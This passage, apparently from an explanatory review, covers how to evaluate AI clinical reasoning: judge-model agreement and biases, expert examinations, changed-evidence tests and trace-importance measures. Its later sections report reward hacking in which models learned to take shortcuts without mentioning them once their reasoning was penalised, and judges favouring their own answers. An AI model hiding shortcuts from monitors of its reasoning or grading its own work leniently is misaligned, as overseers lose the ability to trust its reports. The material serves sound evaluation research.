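The invented table below merges the two lower ratings and comes close to the real result, with a kappa of 0.25.

| | Second grader: exactly right | Second grader: lower |
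|---|---|---|
| First grader: exactly right | 109 | 8 |
| First grader: lower | 9 | 4 |

These graders agree about most of the good plans, but they agree on only 4 of the 21 plans that at least one of them marked down. There are too few poor plans to show whether the graders can recognise one, so a low kappa here doesn't prove that they are careless. The R-IDEA kappa had the same weakness.

Kappa can also be moderate when raw agreement is low. In the emergency department experiment, two physicians gave the same rating only 54% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.51. They used a scale with several levels, and this kappa probably counts near misses as partial agreement.

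A gap between raw agreement and kappa can also have causes other than chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the large audit of judge models, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to explain that gap. But the paper describes the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which would put chance agreement nearer a third. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them. Evaluators should calculate both statistics on the same items.

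### How judge models are prompted and what sways them

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three main ways to prompt a judge model. The judge can choose the better of two answers, score a single answer on a scale, or decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The evaluator may also supply a reference answer.

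The clearest medical evidence of bias is that judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without scoring criteria and slightly smaller when the judges saw the models' names, so style or shared habits of reasoning are more likely causes than name recognition. The study does not show which judge is right, because the physicians' review was still incomplete.

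Pombal and colleagues could identify the errors because some of their criteria were programming tests with known results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test if the code was its own. That ratio compares small error rates, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. On a separate instruction-following test, a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Adding questions will not remove it either, because self-preference belongs to the SG term.

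Position bias has shrunk in recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of two answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the question in the same order. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two older judges, and at most 6 for five models from 2026. But Anand found that a system still won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In Norman and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts that were also strongly biased by position. Repeating a question in the same order can't reveal this bias, so evaluators should ask in both orders and combine the results.

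The evidence on length is mixed, partly because a longer answer may contain more useful information or just padding. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but the longer answers may have been better. Lukassen and colleagues tested padding directly and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, while all five 2026 judges penalised it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular judge, using answers lengthened without adding content.

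Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone also changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

### Patient-specific rubrics in cancer care

Comparing a judge's agreement with experts with the experts' agreement with one another shows how much of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) make this comparison in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They wrote 17,688 criteria for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and used a judge model to mark 30 models at six stages of care.

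The models' strengths varied by stage, much as students' strengths vary by case. Gemini 3.1 scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on decisions in the initial workup (88.1 to 75.6) but lower on decisions about treatment (69.4 to 83.7).

To check the judge, three physicians marked 108 responses without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had marked them. This gave 6,075 pairs of physician and judge ratings.

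| What the criteria cover | Expert and judge agree | Experts agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | 76.30% | 77.59% |
| Use of key evidence | 77.67% | 77.88% |
| Patient's current status | 68.95% | 69.33% |
| No unsupported claims | 84.80% | Not given |
| Safety | 91.17% | Not given |
| All criteria | 80.12% | 84.02% |

In the first three rows, the judge agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another, so most of the overall 3.9-point gap must come from unsupported claims and safety. If the checked cases had the same mix of criteria as the full benchmark, the experts agreed with one another about 97% of the time on those two types of criteria, while the judge agreed with them about 89% of the time. The judge therefore differed most from the experts where they were most consistent and where mistakes could be most serious.

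The number of ratings also makes the check look larger than it was, because the responses concerned only 12 cases and each judge verdict appears in up to three pairs. Zhang and colleagues report raw agreement without kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is likely here because models met most of the safety criteria.

### Finding broken and missing steps

Evaluators can plant errors to test a judge without relying on expert agreement. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 mathematical solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote a middle step in each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Despite its name, the benchmark tests soundness and completeness, not faithfulness.

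| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown one step: caught the broken step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Shown one step: rejected the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Shown the whole solution: reported an error | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Shown the whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Shown the original solution: reported an error | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

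The high detection rates came with many false alarms. Even o4-mini reported an error in four out of ten solutions that people had approved in full.

The judges had more trouble detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.91 and 3.29. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.17 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. That model was also one of the judges, so its reference ratings are only a rough standard.

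The three judges are no longer current, and results from mathematics may not carry over to medicine. But o4-mini missed more planted errors in steps with few mathematical symbols, so AI judges may also miss many errors in clinical notes written almost entirely in words.

### When graders share an error

A judge that matches human agreement can still be wrong, because agreement can't reveal a mistake that every grader makes. If three doctors and a judge model all believed the false rule in the only-cause rationale, they would all approve the rationale and agree perfectly.

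Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each misjudge 10% of rationales independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all misjudge the same rationales, it is wrong 10% of the time.

Judge models seem to share many weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Prompts that made one type change its verdict tended to change the other's too, with a correlation of 0.95. This may be partly because most of the typed models are adapted language models.

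### A minimal agreement study

An ordinary sample of responses may contain very few unusual arguments. If they make up 5% of the sample, a judge could reject every one and still agree with the experts 95% of the time. A study therefore has to include them on purpose. A small but useful version would have these features:

- **Unseen cases:** at least 30 patients whom nobody used to write the rubric or adjust the judge's instructions.
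- **Four rationales per case:** one familiar and sound, one sound but unusual, one with a false step, and one that omits something essential. For the man with the swollen leg, these could be the clot rationale, the danger rationale, the only-cause rationale and the five-step trace with no electrocardiogram. Experts who will not take part in the marking first check each one against the medical evidence.
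- **A frozen rubric:** the criteria, the judge's instructions and the model version stay fixed once marking begins. Jiang and colleagues recommend this for their own rubric, with material that nobody has scored before.
- **Blinded experts:** at least three mark independently, without knowing who wrote a rationale, which of the four types it is, or what marks others gave.
- **Independent judges:** at least two judge models from different families, neither of which wrote the rationales, mark everything more than once. The evaluators must check that each repeat is a fresh answer. In Anand's study, the software initially returned stored replies for 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

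The evaluators should report acceptance rates for each type of rationale, and agreement and kappa for each pair of graders. Thirty cases give only a rough answer, because a judge that accepts all 30 unusual rationales could still have a true rejection rate of almost 10%. The evaluators can also use the same marks to estimate S, SC, SG and E, and then calculate how many cases and graders the full test needs.

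## Questioning the reasoner and changing the evidence

Graders in an agreement study judge a finished text, but a teacher who doubts a trainee's rationale can also ask about it. For example, the teacher could ask, "How sure would you be if both his legs were normal?" The doctor who wrote the clot rationale should become less sure, while the one who wrote the only-cause rationale has to stay certain. Medical educators have several established ways of questioning trainees. With a language model, an evaluator can also change the case and see what happens to the answer.

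### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud exercise, the examinee works through a case and says each thought aloud as it comes. The assessor says little beyond "keep talking", because asking "why?" invites a justification that the examinee might not otherwise have formed. Someone then codes the recording, for example by counting the diagnoses considered and the findings linked to each.

In one variant, a writer turns the spoken thoughts into a concept map, a diagram of linked ideas. Scorers count the key concepts and valid links, or rate how rich and complete the reasoning is. *Summary Descriptions of Clinical Reasoning Assessment Methods From a 2016 Scoping Review* (Daniel, Rencic and Durning, 2019) reports that scorers of concept maps agree well, and that some studies found that scores rise with experience. But each person usually completes very few maps, and no study had compared the scores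 with standardised examinations. The review therefore advises against using maps for examinations with serious consequences.

Maps also miss fast, unconscious pattern recognition, and so do spoken accounts. An experienced doctor may suspect embolism on seeing the leg but have little to report, while a talkative student may recite every step from the textbook. Speaking can also change how a person thinks, as writing may have done for the students who explained their script concordance answers before choosing them.

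### Oral examinations

In an oral examination, one or more examiners question the candidate about a written case, an actor playing a patient, or a real patient. In the structured form, every candidate gets the same main questions. For the man with the swollen leg, these might be "What could be causing this?", "Which test would you order first, and why?" and "What would change your mind?" Examiners score the answers item by item or give one overall rating.

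In an oral examination, the examiner can follow up a vague answer, and the candidate gets no hints from a list of options. The drawback is reliability, which Daniel and colleagues describe as generally low to moderate. It can be high with enough good examiners and cases, for example ten half-hour cases (five hours in total). Overall ratings are typically more reliable than itemised ones. In surgery, scores on structured oral examinations correlated moderately with scores on multiple-choice and practical examinations, but there was little evidence from other fields. Experts advise against basing a high-stakes decision on an oral examination alone.

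An examiner's leniency or strictness can determine whether a candidate passes. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a candidate who deserves 62 meets an examiner who marks everyone four points too low. The candidate fails with 58. If ten examiners each marked one case and only one of them was that strict, the candidate would lose 0.4 points and pass.

Adding more examiners would not remove a bias they all share. Overall ratings of spoken case presentations can reflect style, fluency and confidence, and even clothing can affect oral exam marks. An examiner may mistake a pause for weak reasoning when the candidate is speaking a second language. A confident speaker who gives the only-cause rationale without hesitation benefits from the same bias. Fixed questions and a scoring guide help, but examiners still need to check whether the confident answer is true.

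### Questions about a real record

In chart-stimulated recall, an assessor reads the record of a patient the doctor has treated, questions the doctor about the decisions in it, and gives feedback. Philibert (2018) writes in *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment* that reasoning happens "inside the learner's head". The interview lets the learner explain it. Assessors using UBC CPD's *Chart Stimulated Recall (CSR) Report* (2020), a Canadian form, ask "What specific features led you to this diagnosis or clinical impression?" and whether the doctor considered other conditions.

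Scoring ranges from rating scales and checklists to no score at all. On a form from Emory University, the assessor circles the reasoning skills that a trainee's answers reflect. Under the form's instructions, assessors judge the process, not whether the treatment was right or the trainee knew enough. An assessor who followed them for the man with the swollen leg could give the only-cause rationale credit for using evidence, even though its main rule is false.

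The interview brings out information that the record lacks. But even after six months of training, investigators who scored records without an interview agreed only moderately, and nobody knows how many patients a high-stakes decision would need. Each patient takes the assessor about 25 to 35 minutes. The *Summative Assessment Chart Stimulated Recall Package* (2021) from CPSA, Alberta's medical regulator, sets aside about two hours to discuss 10 of 30 reviewed records, preferably those that raised concerns. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but ten records chosen this way can't show how the doctor usually performs.

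Hindsight is harder to control. By the time of the interview, the doctor may know that the scan found a clot, and can sincerely say that the swollen leg was the deciding factor even if they ordered the scan as a matter of routine. Notes written before the result came back provide a partial check.

A language model's later explanation has an even weaker link to the original decision. When someone asks a model why it chose a scan, it generates new text from the conversation so far, and it may produce a good reason that played no part in the choice. An evaluator can get better evidence by running the model again on a different version of the case.

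### Removing the swollen leg

In a changed-evidence test, the evaluator removes, reverses or adds one finding and keeps everything else the same. The evaluator then gives the model each version in a fresh conversation and asks for its conclusion, confidence and reasons.

Removing a finding is different from reversing it. If the evaluator deletes the sentence about the leg, the model doesn't know whether the leg is swollen. If the evaluator writes that both legs are normal, the model has some evidence against a clot. The earlier figures gave a 15% probability of embolism before the doctor looked at the leg, and 41% afterwards. Suppose also that 40% of the men with an embolism have a swollen leg and 10% of the others do, which keeps the ratio at four. A normal leg then multiplies the odds by 60/90:

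15/85 × 60/90 = 10/85, which is a probability of 10/95, or about 11%.

| Version of the case | Probability of embolism | What should happen to the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One leg is swollen | 41% | The swelling supports embolism |
| No information about the legs | 15% | The argument from the leg disappears |
| Both legs are normal | 11% | The normal legs count slightly against embolism |
| One leg is swollen, and he once broke his wrist | 41% | The wrist makes no difference |

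A model that follows the clot rationale should become less confident without the swelling. It may still order a test, because 15% is too high to ignore, though it might now start with a D-dimer. An evaluator who checked only whether the model ordered a test could wrongly conclude that it had ignored the leg. A model that follows the danger rationale should also keep the test, but drop the remark that the leg makes a clot more likely. The only-cause rationale gives certainty in all four versions, so it fails when the leg changes.

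The evaluator needs only the expected direction of change for this, not a reference rationale. Doctors who start from different estimates can still agree on the direction, because a finding that is four times as common with embolism as without it raises any starting probability between 0 and 1. A doctor who starts at 5% should move to about 17%, and one who starts at 40% should move to about 73%. Both pass, though they may choose different tests and write very different rationales.

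The method still requires someone with the medical knowledge to say whether a finding should make the diagnosis more or less likely, and it can't be used when experts disagree about that. The edited case also has to be consistent. If the notes contain a Wells score that already counts the leg swelling, deleting the swelling leaves a contradiction. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator should run each version several times. A fall from 41% to 35% is weak evidence of an effect if repeats of the same case differ by ten points.

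In a script concordance question, and at each stage of ER-Reason, the evaluator names a finding and asks the model what it changes. Here the evaluator does not reveal which finding is being studied. A model that correctly says a swollen leg matters may still give the same probability whether or not the patient has one. If its rationale cites the swollen leg as the main reason in both cases, the model has also invented a finding in the case without one.

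### Adding another doctor's opinion

An evaluator can also keep the patient's findings unchanged and add a colleague's view of them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering.

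Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list and plan, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. In the expert condition, the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. In the adversarial condition, the list omitted the correct diagnosis, and the plan contained steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them harmful.

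Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every version improved. Adversarial input lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions.

| Model | Change after adversarial input, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | −11.7 |
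| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | +0.2 |

The adversarial result is easier to interpret because the clinician's list contained no new facts about the patient, so a model that had found the correct diagnosis had little reason to drop it. More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 keep the correct diagnosis, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. The cases had also been published, so some models may have memorized the diagnoses, which would make them look more independent than they would be with a new patient.

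Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have improved after expert input partly by copying, since the correct diagnosis was in the text it had just read. The same doubt applies to the physicians' rationales in ER-Reason.

Some models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had graded each harmful step by how badly it could hurt a patient, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that could cause death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting. These rates appear to count a step if it appeared in any of 20 runs, so they overstate the risk from a single answer. When the researchers counted only steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, the average for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to adversarial input in the three models they tested.

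In longer conversations where the clinician argued back, models ranged from highly conformist to dogmatic. Examiners who question a model therefore need to avoid leading questions. A model that abandons a diagnosis of embolism when the examiner sounds doubtful may be responding only to the doubt, so the examiner should challenge sound and unsound answers equally often.

### Cutting the trace short

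A model can respond correctly to changed evidence and still write a trace that has no effect on its answer. To test for this, researchers alter the trace and keep the question the same. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether a trace affects the answer and whether it contains enough information for someone else to reach that answer.

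For the first measure, causal importance, they cut the trace off after each token (a word or part of a word) and make the model answer immediately. They record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer after k tokens, and compare this with the probability p_T after the full trace of T tokens:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer or something else. The divergence is 0 when the original answer has the same probability in both distributions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when that probability is 0 in one distribution and 1 in the other.

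Suppose an evaluator checks five equally spaced points in a trace that ends with "order the scan". If the probability of that answer is 0.95 at every point, the score is 0, because the answer was fixed before the model wrote its reasons. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and finally 0.95, the score is about 0.22. But if it is 0.20 at the first point and 0.95 from the second onwards, the score is only 0.10, even though an early step changed the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the important step came early and the rest was checking.

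The second measure is sufficiency. A program removes any explicit statement of the answer from the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer twice, once from the question and the trace, and once from the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive measure, because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

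They then trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding only correct final answers. In the main experiment, which used the model Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task of rearranging tables of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

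This is probably because the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 points. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, much smaller than current commercial systems, and none of the tasks was clinical. The results show that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee useful traces, but they do not show how often larger models have the same problem.

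Two changes to the training helped. In one, the model first learned from a stronger model's explanations, which raised both measures and accuracy on eight tasks where the traces had been nearly useless. In the other, the researchers added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, and both measures improved without a clear loss of accuracy. Sufficiency still improved when they removed paraphrases of the question to check that the model was not just copying the question into its trace.

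### When the reasoning itself earns the reward

Adding a score for the trace to the reward is risky, because a model can learn to improve the score by changing only what it writes. Suppose a shortcut that fools the automatic marker earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning the shortcut in the trace loses 0.5 points. Training will then favour using the shortcut without mentioning it, which earns the full point, over using it and mentioning it, which earns 0.5.

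Google described a case of this in October 2026. A penalty meant for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why the company avoids penalising what a model writes there. It was a small training run that did not feed into any released model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

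- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Open shortcuts would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in terms mostly reflects a change in wording. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the comparison rests on only two runs.

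Other companies have made similar mistakes without finding such clear damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models through their reasoning, but could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three models to grading in 8% of training episodes. The harm probably depends on how strongly the reward favours particular wording and whether the model has a high-reward shortcut to hide.

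Even a reward that ignores the content of the reasoning can influence its wording. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to take shortcuts. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing text that its original version would have been unlikely to write. That model's reasoning did not reflect its shortcuts, while the other model's did. The researchers describe their experiments as small and preliminary.

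Once a score is used in training, evaluators can no longer treat it as independent evidence of good reasoning. Suppose a developer penalises the sentence "only pulmonary embolism causes chest pain and breathlessness together". The model might learn that other conditions cause both symptoms, or it might just stop writing the sentence and remain as certain as before. Its rubric score could rise by the same amount either way. Evaluators could tell the two apart by removing the swollen leg from the case, which should lower the model's confidence in embolism only if it has learned about the other conditions.

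The developer should therefore keep some tests out of training and base them on what the model does when the evidence changes. The same caution applies to the rewards Yu and colleagues propose. These rewards depend on more than wording, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on them would hide a shortcut.

### Consistently wrong

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Suppose it starts from a 1% probability of embolism for this man instead of 15%. The swollen leg raises its estimate to about 4%, and removing that detail from the case lowers it to 1% again. Both changes are in the right direction and of the right size, but the model may recommend sending home a man who urgently needs a test.

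A false rule can also produce the correct response to the change. Suppose the doctor who gave the only-cause rationale revises it to "only embolism causes chest pain, breathlessness and a swollen leg together". This doctor is certain of embolism when the leg is swollen, but loses that certainty when the swelling is removed because the rule no longer applies, as the test requires. If a model wrote the same rule and relied on it, its trace could also score well on causal importance and sufficiency, because the rule would determine the answer and another model could follow it to the same conclusion.

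Further changes might expose the rule. An evaluator could add that the man strained his calf yesterday and has pneumonia on his chest X-ray, then see whether the model still answers with certainty. But to think of this change, the evaluator must already know that a strained calf and a chest infection can together cause all three findings.
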